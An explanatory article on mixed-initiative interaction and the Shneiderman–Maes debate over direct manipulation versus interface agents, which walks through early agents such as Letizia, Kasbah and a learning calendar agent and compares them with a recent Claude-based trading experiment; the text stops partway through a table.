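# Mixed-initiative interaction and the debate between direct manipulation and interface agents

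## What are direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed initiative?

Direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed-initiative interaction are three ways of dividing work between a person and a computer program. They come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to make computers easier to use. In direct manipulation, the person does the work by acting on objects visible on a screen. An interface agent is a program that learns a user's habits and makes suggestions or acts on the user's behalf. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the program may take the next step, depending on the situation.

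In the 1990s, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland advocated direct manipulation, while Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory advocated interface agents. Their public debates were published as Shneiderman and Maes (1997).

### One email, handled three ways

Suppose an email arrives on Monday from a colleague called Ana, who asks to meet on Thursday at two to go over the budget.

Under direct manipulation, the user opens a calendar and sees the week laid out as a grid. Two o'clock on Thursday is empty, so the user drags a block across that hour and types Ana's name on it. If the block lands on Wednesday by mistake, the user can see the error and drag the block one column over. The program does only what the user tells it to do. It doesn't help with reading the message, so the user has to copy the day and hour from the message to the calendar.

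An interface agent could take over the whole job. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a calendar agent that stored what its user did with each meeting invitation and compared every new invitation with the stored ones. It suggested a response when it had some confidence in its prediction of what the user would do, and responded without asking when it had more. The user could call up a report of what it had done. With such an agent, Ana gets an answer in seconds and the user never has to look at the message. But if the user has always accepted Ana's invitations, the agent will accept this one too, even if the user has promised to be at a school concert this Thursday and hasn't written it down anywhere.

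When the two work together, the program picks the day and hour out of Ana's message, opens the calendar at Thursday and puts a draft appointment there. The user saves it, drags it to three o'clock or deletes it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used a system of this kind, LookOut, as the main example in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He wrote that the aim was to couple automated services with direct manipulation. The program creates the draft from a guess about what the user wants, but the draft is an ordinary calendar block that the user can correct in the usual way.

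### Direct manipulation

Shneiderman introduced the term "direct manipulation" in the early 1980s, when most computer users typed commands. To copy a letter onto a disk, a user had to remember the command's name, the order of its parts and the exact file name. A typing mistake produced an error message or, worse, a valid command that did something else.

In 1997, Shneiderman restated the three criteria for direct manipulation in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. First, the objects and actions of interest stay continuously visible, as the week's appointments do in the calendar. Second, the user works by physical actions, such as dragging, or by pressing labeled buttons, instead of using complex syntax. Third, every operation is rapid, incremental and reversible, and the user can see its effect immediately. The criteria depend on one another,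 since users can correct a mistake only if they can both see it and reverse it.

Shneiderman derived a long list of benefits from these principles. Novices learn the basics from a short demonstration, occasional users remember how things work, and error messages are rarely necessary. Users feel less anxious because they can reverse what they do, and they gain confidence because they start each action. Most of these claims rest on his experience as a designer. The measurements he cites support a narrower claim, that people who searched databases of homes and films by moving sliders for values such as the number of bedrooms or the length of a film found what they wanted faster than people who typed questions in ordinary language.

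Some of the groundwork for direct manipulation was laid before it had that name. Alan Kay, whose group at the Xerox PARC laboratory developed windows and icons in the 1970s, recalls in *User Interface* (Kay, 1989) that text editors used to have separate "insert" and "replace" modes, so the same keystroke did different things depending on a setting the user might have forgotten. Kay's solution was to let a selection have zero width, as the blinking cursor between two letters does today. Users could then insert, replace and delete text through the same visible action of replacing a selection, since inserting replaces nothing with something and deleting replaces something with nothing.

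### Interface agents and indirect management

Kay's essay ends by arguing that personal computing, which had so far concentrated on people's communication with themselves and their tools, should now also take in their colleagues and their agents, "computer processes that act as guide, as coach, and as amanuensis" (a secretary who takes dictation). Kay contrasted two ways people have extended their reach, wielding tools and managing others who work toward their goals. Kay conceded that management is less glamorous than a hero with a sword, but credited it with creating civilization.

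Tools and agents have different design requirements. In *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, Parry summarizes Kay's argument that the important thing about a tool is how efficiently a person can handle it, while people most want to know how far they can trust an agent. Kay therefore expected agents to spread quickly where mistakes are easy to undo and slowly where they are not. In a calendar, the user can delete a wrong appointment in a second but cannot so easily take back an acceptance that Ana has already read.

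Maes and Kozierok credit Kay with the phrase "indirect management", which stuck. They complained that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor every event, a growing burden as more untrained people came to use computers for more things. Under indirect management, the person and the agent both start communication, monitor events and perform tasks. They modelled the agent on a personal assistant, who may be of little use at first because they don't know the employer's habits, but who takes over more of the work as they become familiar with them. Maes and Kozierok thought the slow start was an advantage, since the employer also needs time to learn how the assistant makes decisions.

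Computer makers of the period often gave the assistant a face. Apple's 1987 video about an imagined product, the Knowledge Navigator, showed a helpful young man in a bow tie. But the assistant doesn't need a face. Shneiderman describes a variant with no character on the screen, in which the system merely records how the user performs and adapts its menus or messages to match. Maes's definition, which MIT News reported in 1995, doesn't require a face either: a software agent is a process in the world of computers and networks that can operate autonomously to fulfill a set of tasks.

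The meaning of "agent" has since shifted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use to accomplish a task. Such a system is a language-model agent, which uses a language model and software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent predicted one action at a time from a record of its user's past actions. A language-model agent can work out the steps from a request in plain words, without such a record.

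### Initiative

Taking the initiative means taking the next step without being told to, whether that step is an action, a suggestion or a question. It does not require intelligence. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, by Erickson, describes an energy management system in an Apple building that turned the lights off after a set interval outside working hours. One Saturday evening it did so while a father and his six-year-old daughter were there, and the girl asked who had turned out the lights. The system had taken the initiative without learning anyone's habits or estimating what anyone wanted.

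Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the first known use of "mixed initiative" to Jaime Carbonell, who in 1970 applied it to SCHOLAR, a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. SCHOLAR stored its subject as a network of facts and generated text, questions and answers from that network. It could therefore question the student, and the student could also interrupt to question the program. A program limited to questions that an author had written in advance could question students but couldn't answer theirs.

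Researchers at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm where Carbonell had built SCHOLAR, later ran experiments on what made this kind of tutoring effective. Going back over the material in more depth on a second pass helped most, while letting students ask questions helped only a little. The designers of a related program, which taught people to use a text editor, kept mixed initiative because they did not want students to feel caught in a situation they could not control. That reason is close to Shneiderman's for direct manipulation, and it is separate from the claim that people learn more.

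No agreed definition has emerged since. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of short essays by Hearst, Allen and colleagues, describes a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. This definition requires the interaction to go well, so one in which the program interrupts at a bad moment would not count as mixed-initiative. The looser sense, in which either party may take the initiative as the situation warrants, also covers interactions that go badly.

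Taking turns does not by itself make a dialogue mixed-initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) gives the example of an automated telephone line for ordering pizza, which must collect the size, topping and crust. A caller who simply answers each question leaves the initiative with the system. Another caller, asked for a size, replies "sausage". A mixed-initiative system records the topping, asks for the size again and skips its later question about toppings. In the paper's notation, I marks who takes the initiative, R marks who responds, and s and c stand for system and caller. A plain question and answer is (Is Rc), while the sausage exchange is (Is (Ic Rs) Rc), with the caller's move nested between the system's question and the caller's eventual answer. Even with three items to collect, a caller can group and order them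 in 13 ways, and the system leads throughout in only one of these.

James Allen of the University of Rochester, one of the 1999 essayists, sorted such behavior into levels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues place the caller's "sausage" at a basic level, unsolicited reporting, in which one party volunteers information out of turn. A calendar program does this when it reports, unasked, that Ana's proposed hour clashes with a dental appointment. At another level, a party opens a subdialogue, a short side exchange to clear something up. The program might ask a clarifying question, which a system uses to find out what the user wants before it goes on, such as whether Ana means this Thursday or next. At another, each party leads on subtasks fixed in advance, so the program might always book the room. At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate who will lead. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give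 the example of a husband and wife who both come home with news, and the husband asks who should go first. A program would do the same if it asked whether the user would like to pick the time or leave that to the program.

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* argues that a model of who is leading the conversation doesn't fully capture how people collaborate, and it separates initiative in the dialogue from initiative in the task. A program that asks "which Thursday?" briefly leads the conversation, but the user still decides what will happen. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Ferguson and Allen (2005) reserve "true" mixed-initiative dialogue for systems in which goals can come from either the user or the system. A program that only helps with Ana's meeting would not meet that standard, but one that proposed, unprompted, to cancel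 a weekly meeting that nobody attends would.

### Probability given evidence, and expected utility

A program that takes the initiative has to work from incomplete evidence about what its user wants. It can use two ideas from probability and decision theory to do this, both of which a walker also needs when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is known. Suppose that it rains on 30 days out of 100, and that the morning sky is dark on 24 of those 30 wet days and on 16 of the 70 dry ones. Before looking out of the window, a walker should put the chance of rain at 30%. Rain follows 24 of the 40 dark mornings, so the probability of rain given a dark sky is 24/40, or 60%. Rain follows 6 of the 60 clear mornings, so the probability of rain given a clear sky is 10%. The order of the terms matters, because the probability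 of a dark sky given rain is 24/30, or 80%.

Whether the walker should take an umbrella depends on both the probability of rain and how much they mind getting wet. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, staying dry with both hands free might have a utility of 100 and getting soaked a utility of 0, while carrying the umbrella might have a utility of 70 in the rain and 80 on a dry day.

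| Choice | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry | Expected utility, dark sky | Expected utility, clear sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 70 | 80 | 74 | 79 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 | 40 | 90 |

The top entry for a dark sky is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74, and the others are calculated the same way. The walker should carry the umbrella under a dark sky and leave it at home under a clear one. If the walker is also carrying the only copy of a manuscript, getting soaked has a utility of −200. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella behind under a clear sky then drops to 0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 100 = 70, below the 79 for carrying it. The walker should now take the umbrella even though the chance of rain is still 10%, because getting soaked would be much worse.

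In the email task, the evidence is the words of Ana's message instead of the sky. The program uses them to estimate how probable it is that the user wants an appointment. This is an example of goal inference, which means estimating the probability that a user has a given goal from their behavior or words. The utilities are also the user's, such as the bother of typing in the appointment by hand or the embarrassment of accepting a meeting and then not turning up. Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting, asking and waiting combines the probability with these utilities, so a program that applies it needs a number for that embarrassment, and few users have ever assigned one.

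## What did Shneiderman and Maes disagree about, and what did each concede?

Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in early 1997, in January at IUI 97, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and in March at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction in Atlanta. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates. They disagreed about whether users should delegate tasks to a program that acts on its own estimate of what they want. Maes accepted that an agent needs a good direct-manipulation interface and that users must be able to understand and control it. Shneiderman accepted that a program might usefully learn about its user in the background, as long as the controls stayed predictable.

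Shneiderman could point to two decades of commercial products, while Maes had a set of prototypes, one young company and a forecast. The organizers of the second debate acknowledged in a press release, CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), that successful agents were still very rare.

### Shneiderman's demonstrations

Shneiderman spent much of his opening speech showing videotapes of software from his laboratory. One program, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as colored dots on one screen. A dot's horizontal position showed the film's year, its height showed the film's popularity in video rentals, and its color showed the type of film. Users dragged a slider to remove films that were too long, or pressed a button to keep only dramas, and the dots changed within 100 milliseconds. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared,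 and users could click on one to see a description and the cast.

The speed was part of the design because users who see dots vanish as they move the slider can tell what it does and where the films cluster, without having to remember the previous screen. Shneiderman (1994), in *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking*, reported that delays of more than two or three tenths of a second were distracting. He also reported a test of a sister program, HomeFinder, which plotted 1,100 homes on a map of Washington, DC. Eighteen psychology students searched the same data with the sliders, with a ten-page paper list, and with Symantec's Q&A, which took questions typed in English. On the three hardest tasks, the students were significantly faster with the sliders than with either alternative. This is decent evidence against paper and the language software of the time, but the study did not include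 an agent.

Shneiderman's most persuasive example came from the records of 4,700 young offenders at a department of juvenile justice. The display plotted each offender's age against the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more dots lay above that limit than the department had expected. The display also showed some yellow lines, which Shneiderman's team took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that these offenders all came from one county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same charge of narcotics possession. They had been caught in drug busts and had gone onto treatment plans together. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

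This is a good argument against replacing the display with an agent, because a programmer could have written a check for mass arrests, but nobody had thought of them. It is a weaker argument against adding an agent to the display. It also depends on records that already contain an age, a date and a charge to plot.

LifeLines, another of the programs, showed a single person's history. Each of a youth's placements, such as a detention center or a drug program, appeared as a line, which was thicker if the placement followed a conviction for auto theft. Clicking on the drug program highlighted the burglary case that led to it and the name of the person who had requested the placement. Critical facts such as a suicide risk stayed visible on the overview. Shneiderman wanted to use the same design for medical records, and he called it effective for them in his paper for the January conference, but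 he gave no measurements.

In all of these programs, the user first sees an overview, then zooms in, filters out what is irrelevant and asks for details. Shneiderman argued that people who work this way feel in control, and so can take responsibility for their decisions.

Shneiderman's case against agents rested mainly on predictability. He argued that when a system changes its own behavior, users have to stop and work out what happened, and may become anxious because they can't predict the next change or get back to the earlier state. Asking permission first helps, but it also interrupts the user. He thought that even occasional surprises would put people off, and he cited pilots who switch off their autopilots and people who don't trust themselves to program a video recorder.

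Maes also used the video recorder as evidence, but for the other side. In the position statements for the Atlanta debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she took the clocks blinking 12:00 in homes around the world as a sign that untrained people could not cope with the devices they owned. The example doesn't settle much, because a video recorder of the period had neither an agent nor a visible, reversible interface. Newer models set their clocks from a broadcast signal, and the CHI 97 press release describes this as a simple agent for a simple problem, of a kind that the skeptics thought would not scale up.

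### Maes's agents

Maes defined a software agent by four differences from ordinary software. An agent is personalized, holding information about one user's habits and interests. It is proactive, meaning it can take the initiative. It keeps running while the user does something else, and it adapts as the user's interests change.

Maes gave two reasons why people would need such programs. The first, which she had also given in 1993, was that untrained users had more and more to do. The second was that the screen now showed a network that other people changed all the time, whereas twenty years earlier a computer had one user, and every file was where that user had put it.

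Maes overstated her case when she said that nobody could visualize the Web at all because it had no structure. Shneiderman had just shown a picture from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory of a text collection in which related documents formed mountains and clusters. But Maes was right that the network changes while its users are away. An agent can monitor it overnight, when nobody is looking at a display.

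Her examples came from her own group at MIT. One was Henry Lieberman's Letizia, which looked ahead while its user browsed the Web. In *Autonomous Interface Agents*, Lieberman (1997) describes how it built a profile from the words on the pages the user visited. It gave the most weight to words that were frequent on a page but rare in general. The standard version of this measure multiplies the number of times a word appears on the page by log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word found on every page gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0, while "scuba" scores highly on a page about diving.

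While the user read, Letizia searched every page one link away, then those two links away, and displayed the promising ones in a separate window. When the user moved to a new page, the search started again from there. In Lieberman's example, a user reads about France, then about jazz, and then opens a calendar of events in Boston. Letizia brings up an announcement of a French jazz festival a couple of links further on. Lieberman described the design but reported no user study, so the paper doesn't show that Letizia helped people find more of what they wanted.

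The Remembrance Agent drew on things the user had already seen. *Remembrance Agent* (Rhodes and Starner, 1996) describes a program that runs all the time and lists documents that might be relevant to whatever is on the screen. Maes said that when she opened an email, the agent showed her earlier messages from the same person, which was useful because she might have forgotten to answer one.

Firefly recommended films and music. It grew out of research on Ringo, which Shardanand and Maes designed and described in *Social Information Filtering* (1995). Ringo recommended albums to a user by finding other people with similar tastes, a technique called collaborative filtering.

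Kasbah went furthest, because its agents could close a deal. Maes's example was a seller who wants $12 for a U2 album, will accept $9 and has two months to sell it. The agent starts at $12 and lowers its price over time. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, describe three strategies. An "anxious" seller lowers the price in a straight line, a "greedy" one holds out until near the end, and a "cool-headed" one falls in between. Their description fits the formula

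price = start − (start − lowest) × xᵏ,

where x is the fraction of the time that has passed and k is 1 for anxious, 2 for cool-headed and 3 for greedy. Halfway through the two months, an anxious agent would be asking $10.50 for the album, a cool-headed one $11.25 and a greedy one about $11.63.

Chavez, Maes and colleagues tried Kasbah on 171 guests at a one-day symposium in October 1996. The guests received a few objects and some play money, and created 625 agents to trade them, 510 of which made deals. The guests enjoyed it so much that some skipped talks to follow their agents closely.

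The trial supports Shneiderman more than the deal count suggests. Chavez and colleagues had simplified the agents after early tests because people seemed uncomfortable delegating a purchase to an agent whose behavior was complex and hard to predict. They concluded that trust, more than the state of AI, would limit how sophisticated a trading agent could be. Users also changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, which is a lot of supervision for six hours of trading small items like mugs and chocolates. Some of this was surely due to novelty, and people might have watched their agents less in a longer trial. Still, Maes had promised that users would not have to waste time trying to make ten dollars, and the trial did not test whether the agents saved them time.

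### Complementary styles and the "half point"

In the January debate, Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and are not an alternative to it. She argued that an agent uses an application much as a person would, and that the person still needs a good interface for everything the agent doesn't do. For example, no agent could predict every film she might want, so she would still have to look some up herself.

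Maes's printed statement for Atlanta was less accommodating, saying that if untrained consumers were to use computers effectively, direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". The two positions are compatible if direct manipulation gives way for some tasks and remains for others, but Maes and colleagues billed the event as a contest between two styles, and her statement describes people no longer exercising complete control. Shneiderman noticed a similar gap between her earlier papers and her opening speech, and joked that there were two Pattie Maeses. He chose the newer one and said her last slide, on the user's need for understanding and control, "might have been written by me".

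Maes also suggested that they disagreed because they worked on different problems. Shneiderman's users, she said, were professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people on a messy, changing Web. This is only partly true. Her description fits the juvenile-justice records but not FilmFinder, since anyone might want to choose a film. Firefly also helped people choose films, so Shneiderman's laboratory had built a display to search for much the same task that Maes's had handled with a program that made recommendations.

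Maes and Shneiderman therefore disagreed partly about what people want from a computer. Maes said that users are sometimes couch potatoes who would rather wait for a suggestion than work sliders. She added that even a perfect interface for repairing her car would not make her repair it, because she wanted somebody else to do it. Shneiderman had no direct answer to this. Better controls reduce the effort of a task, but they don't help people who don't want to do it.

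Maes proposed that FilmFinder keep its dots and sliders while an agent learned the user's tastes and highlighted promising areas of the screen. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive systems, which allowed for something similar. He distinguished two levels of software. In the user interface, people want to be able to predict what will happen. "Below the table", clever algorithms such as collaborative filtering may adapt freely, as long as they don't interfere with that prediction. For example, when users save a file, the computer juggles disk space in complicated ways, but the file is there when they look for it. Similarly, a car's engine adjusts to the temperature and the fuel mixture, but the car still goes when drivers step on the gas.

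These analogies cover less than Maes needed. An engine adapts so that the same pedal always has the same effect, whereas a recommender adapts so that its list differs from user to user and month to month. The user can predict where the list will appear and that ignoring it does no harm, but not what will be on it. If Shneiderman considered that predictable enough, he had conceded most of what Firefly and Letizia did, but if he meant that the same action must always give the same result, he had conceded only the parts of software that users never notice.

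Shneiderman praised Firefly, which suggests the looser reading. But he also said he had searched its website for agents and found none, only a pleasant direct-manipulation interface from a company that used to be called Agents, Inc. Maes replied that the agent was still there, tracking preferences and making recommendations. They were describing the same program, and by this point they were partly arguing about the word "agent".

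Maes remarked that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat used that camera to photograph the debate in Atlanta, and almost all of his pictures came out useless because it focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame, which happened to be a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that using an agent takes some knowledge. He divided the blame among himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for providing too little feedback. The story is evidence against automation that gives no sign of what it has done, but not against autofocus itself, which works for people who know where to point it.

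### Cockpits and the price of a mistake

An audience member pointed out that users often make mistakes, and asked how either position applied to medical systems and cockpits. Maes narrowed her claim in reply. She expected it to be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing, so she worked on tasks where a wrong answer does little harm, such as when a Web agent suggests a dull page. Lieberman made this a design rule, "suggest rather than act", and wrote that people's fear of agents making bad decisions without their consent was "not without justification".

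This was the most useful concession in the debate, because it replaces a question about agents in general with one about how much harm particular errors do. It also limits what Maes could promise. Letizia is well within that limit, and so is Kasbah when it is trading a used album. But in Atlanta she predicted a social revolution in which almost anyone would have the kind of support staff then available only to the privileged few. People rely on such staff for contracts and travel, where a mistake can be expensive, and the agents she defended in January could not have done that work.

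Shneiderman answered the cockpit question with research on supervisory control, in which people oversee automatic systems such as nuclear reactors. He said operators do best when they clearly understand what their actions will do. If they are unsure, they disengage the automation, even when it might have helped. In an emergency people can't solve new problems and do only what they have rehearsed, so the system should be simple and the training thorough.

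That is sensible advice, but it doesn't rule out automation. If operators switch off a system because they don't understand it, its designers have a reason to make it easier to understand, but this doesn't show that the operators would do better without it. He also didn't address the questioner's premise that people with full control make mistakes too.

### Faces, speech and plain language

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about human-like characters than the audience may have expected. Shneiderman thought such characters mislead designers, deceive users and take away users' sense of having done the job themselves. The failures he listed included chatty bank machines, a talking postal kiosk called Postal Buddy and Microsoft's BOB, which put cartoon helpers on the screen. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. When Shneiderman quoted an old passage of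 hers about agents that would look like "living entities on the screen", she answered that it came from separate work on characters in virtual worlds.

An audience member thought speech would reopen the question, since research at Stanford had found that people can't help treating a talking computer as a person. Shneiderman expected speech to remain a niche tool for disabled users and for people whose hands or eyes are busy. He said that speaking takes up short-term and working memory, whereas people can point and think at the same time. Maes largely agreed, and added that speech systems often didn't understand her accent, but she saw a use for speech as a second channel. For example, Lieberman had taught an agent a procedure by performing it with the mouse and telling the agent aloud which corner of a shape to watch.

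Shneiderman was harsher about natural-language interfaces, which take instructions in ordinary English. He said natural language "has not been a success" and called direct manipulation "the surviving technology". He named three natural-language products that had disappeared, including Q&A, which had performed worse than his sliders in the HomeFinder test.

Language models have overturned that verdict. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the idea of Kasbah almost 30 years later, giving 69 Anthropic employees a Claude agent each to buy and sell their belongings.

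| | Kasbah, 1996 | Project Deal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Nine kinds, from mugs to cameras | Over 500 items, including a snowboard and a broken folding bike |
| Instructions to the agent | Two price limits and one of three strategies | An interview of under ten minutes in ordinary language |
| Bargaining | Two fixed messages, one to ask a price and one to make an offer | Free conversation between agents |
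| User's control once trading began | Could change or delete an agent | None |
| Outcome | 510 of 625 agents made deals | 186 deals worth just over $4,000 |

In 1997, no program could have carried out the Project Deal interviews or the haggling. The participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from the company that makes the models, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public would think. Still, the project shows that people can now delegate a fairly open-ended task in plain words.

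Shneiderman also doubted that vague statements of goals would usually be effective, or that a computer could easily work out what users intend. This doubt has held up better than his first. For example, one participant's agent matched his tastes correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The participants also had little idea how well their agents were doing. In two parallel markets, Anthropic secretly assigned people at random to a strong model or a weaker one. The median price was $12, and for the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results from the weaker one.

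Plain instructions did not always give people the control they seemed to offer, either. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on what participants paid or, after accounting for their higher asking prices, on what they received. In Kasbah, by contrast, the frugal setting was associated with lower purchase prices for almost every kind of good, though users had also chosen their own price limits. Some Kasbah users created three agents with different strategies to sell the same object, to check that each behaved as described. A menu of three strategies is a poor way to express what somebody wants, but it is easy to test. Shneiderman correctly expected that users would find it hard to predict and check the results of instructions given in language, though he was wrong about whether such instructions would work.

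### What was left to settle

By the end, neither speaker defended an agent without a proper interface or objected to learning algorithms as such. They still disagreed about how much initiative software should take. Maes wanted it to bring up things users had not thought to ask for, and to act for them while they were busy elsewhere. Shneiderman favored automation that made users more productive while they kept control and responsibility. One questioner asked how much autonomous behavior a direct manipulation interface could include before it was effectively an agent. Shneiderman replied that he was "sort of not answering" because he didn't want to work in those terms.

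They also disagreed about how to deal with growing complexity. Maes argued that designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons. Lieberman made the point more precisely, arguing that an interface eventually runs out of room if every capability needs its own command. Shneiderman instead wanted to let users build their own automation by recording a series of on-screen actions as a macro and replaying it. He admitted it was embarrassing that graphical interfaces still had no such tools after being widely available for 15 years.

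Shneiderman's conference paper discussed EAGER, a program that shows how close the two approaches could come. When EAGER detected two similar sequences in a user's actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to do the rest. Its designer, Allen Cypher, had success with two tasks in a test with seven people. Shneiderman found this encouraging but hard to generalize, and thought that users would quickly distrust a program that sometimes guessed wrong. He preferred that users state the pattern themselves, while Maes would have had the program find it.

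In closing, Shneiderman mainly asked the agent researchers to stop arguing about which system was friendlier and to report on real users doing real tasks, in controlled experiments, usability studies or simple observation. Maes replied that agent research already differed from older AI in building complete systems and testing them. But neither speaker described an experiment in which people did the same task with and without an agent. The HomeFinder comparison did not include an agent, and Maes reported no comparison for Kasbah, which did use agents.

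Such an experiment also needs the right measures. Shneiderman wanted to know how long people take to learn a task, how fast they perform it, how many errors they make and how much they remember later, with satisfaction as a secondary measure. These measures suit a task that the experimenter sets in advance. They would not capture the benefit of learning about the French jazz festival, because nobody had set the user the task of finding it. Rhodes and Maes (2000), in *Just-in-time information retrieval agents*, later stressed that users of such an agent need not have a question in mind, or even know that the information exists. Rhodes ran experiments for a thesis that Maes supervised, *Just-in-time information retrieval*, and measured something closer to the benefit Maes had claimed. The experiments showed that such agents led people to view and use information they would otherwise not have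 looked at.

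## How did the first assistants decide whether to act?

The calendar agent that Maes and Kozierok built at MIT decided whether to act based on one number, its confidence in its prediction of what the user would do with a meeting invitation. It compared that number with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold it did nothing, between the two it made a suggestion, and above the higher one it answered the invitation itself.

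The user set both thresholds, and the agent learned nearly everything else from the user's past behavior. Later researchers found cases that this scheme handled badly, and most tried to fix it. Two of them instead stopped using confidence and had the agent and the user work from a shared plan.

### From past cases to a prediction

Maes and Kozierok wanted an agent that needed very little programming. If experts had to write down all the scheduling knowledge it needed, the work would be enormous and the result would not adapt to one person's habits. If users had to write the rules themselves, they would need to notice where a rule could help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. So the agent relied on a stored record of past situations and the user's response to each. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) used 32 features to describe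 each situation, covering the meeting, any meetings it clashed with, and the rest of the user's day and week.

When a new invitation arrives, the agent measures how far it is from each stored one:

distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₂d₃₂

Here d is the difference between the two situations on one feature, and w is the weight of that feature. The agent gets both from its record. Two senders count as close if the user has tended to treat their invitations alike. The weight depends on the feature's value in the new invitation. If the user has nearly always accepted Ana's invitations, the sender has a large weight when Ana writes, but it may have a small weight when the invitation comes from someone whose invitations the user declines half the time.

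The agent then takes the closest few cases (five in Kozierok and Maes's trial). It scores each action the user took in them by adding up 1/distance for the cases with that action. Suppose the five cases closest to Ana's invitation are four acceptances, at distances 2, 3, 4 and 4, and one refusal, at distance 6. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.33 and declining scores 1/6 = 0.17, so the agent predicts that the user will accept.

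Its confidence in the prediction is

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × t/m

where m is the number of cases it consulted. For the predicted action, d₁ is the distance to the nearest case and n₁ is the number of cases. For all other actions, d₂ and n₂ are the same two quantities, with n₂ never less than 1. The last factor, t/m, is the share of the consulted cases that lie within a maximum distance, and it lowers the confidence of an agent that has seen little of the kind before. A negative result counts as zero. (Both papers print the condition for a negative result with its inequality sign the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

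The confidence for Ana's invitation is (1 − (2/4) / (6/1)) × 5/5 = 0.92. If the record had contained three acceptances at distances of 2, 3 and 4 and two refusals at 2.5 and 5, the agent would still have predicted an acceptance, but with a confidence of only 0.47.

A confidence of 0.92 means that the nearest precedents mostly agree. It is not a probability, and the formula doesn't ensure that such predictions are right 92% of the time. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kozierok and Maes left the user to judge it, and planned to provide a graph of the agent's past predictions, marked right or wrong.

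### "Tell-me" and "do-it"

Maes and Kozierok called the lower threshold "tell-me" and the higher one "do-it". The user could set them separately for each kind of action, for example by requiring more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse. In the earlier paper, the user could also bar the agent from acting alone on meetings less than a certain time away.

The thresholds let users delegate gradually, which was Maes and Kozierok's answer to Shneiderman's worry that users would lose control. A cautious user could start with suggestions only and let the agent act once its suggestions had proved reliable. The agent could also justify a suggestion by showing similar invitations and what the user had done with them, which is easier to follow than a formula.

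When a prediction was wrong, the agent stored the correct action as a new case. It also asked the user whether its importance rating for a person or topic was wrong, and adjusted the rating to match the answer. For example, if the user accepted an invitation that the agent had expected them to decline, and gave the sender's importance as the reason, the agent raised the sender's rating.

Kozierok and Maes tested seven of these agents on simulated users. They invented a professor, her director and six students, most of them modeled on real people. They gave each person a timetable and preferred meeting times, wrote several months' worth of meeting requests, and chose replies to suit each person's characteristics. The agents made fewer wrong predictions over time, and their confidence became high for most correct predictions and low for almost all wrong ones. Kozierok and Maes plotted the results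 without giving error rates, and they left out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random.

This shows that the algorithm can find regularities when they exist. Regularities were bound to exist here because the researchers had chosen the replies to fit characteristics they themselves had assigned. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real people to slow the learning. By 1993 they were trying the calendar agent in their own office.

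The simulation tested the agent's predictions but not the thresholds. No user had to deal with an unwanted suggestion or a meeting the agent had wrongly accepted, and the thresholds drawn on the published plot were only settings that a user might choose. The plot covers about 50 predictions, so a user who wanted separate thresholds for accepting, declining and rescheduling would have had few cases of the rarer actions to base them on.

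### A message that belongs in two folders

An email agent used the same method to learn where its user filed messages. In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), Fleming and Cohen describe a case where the method fails. The user files messages from David Fleming in a folder called David, and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in a folder called Hockey. A message from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool" could then go in either folder.

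The agent has given the sender a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88, the list of people copied in 0.08 and the date 0.01. The four closest past messages are these:

| Past message | Distance from the new one | Where the user filed it |
|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | 0.8714 | David |
| David Fleming, "Hi" | 0.8892 | David |
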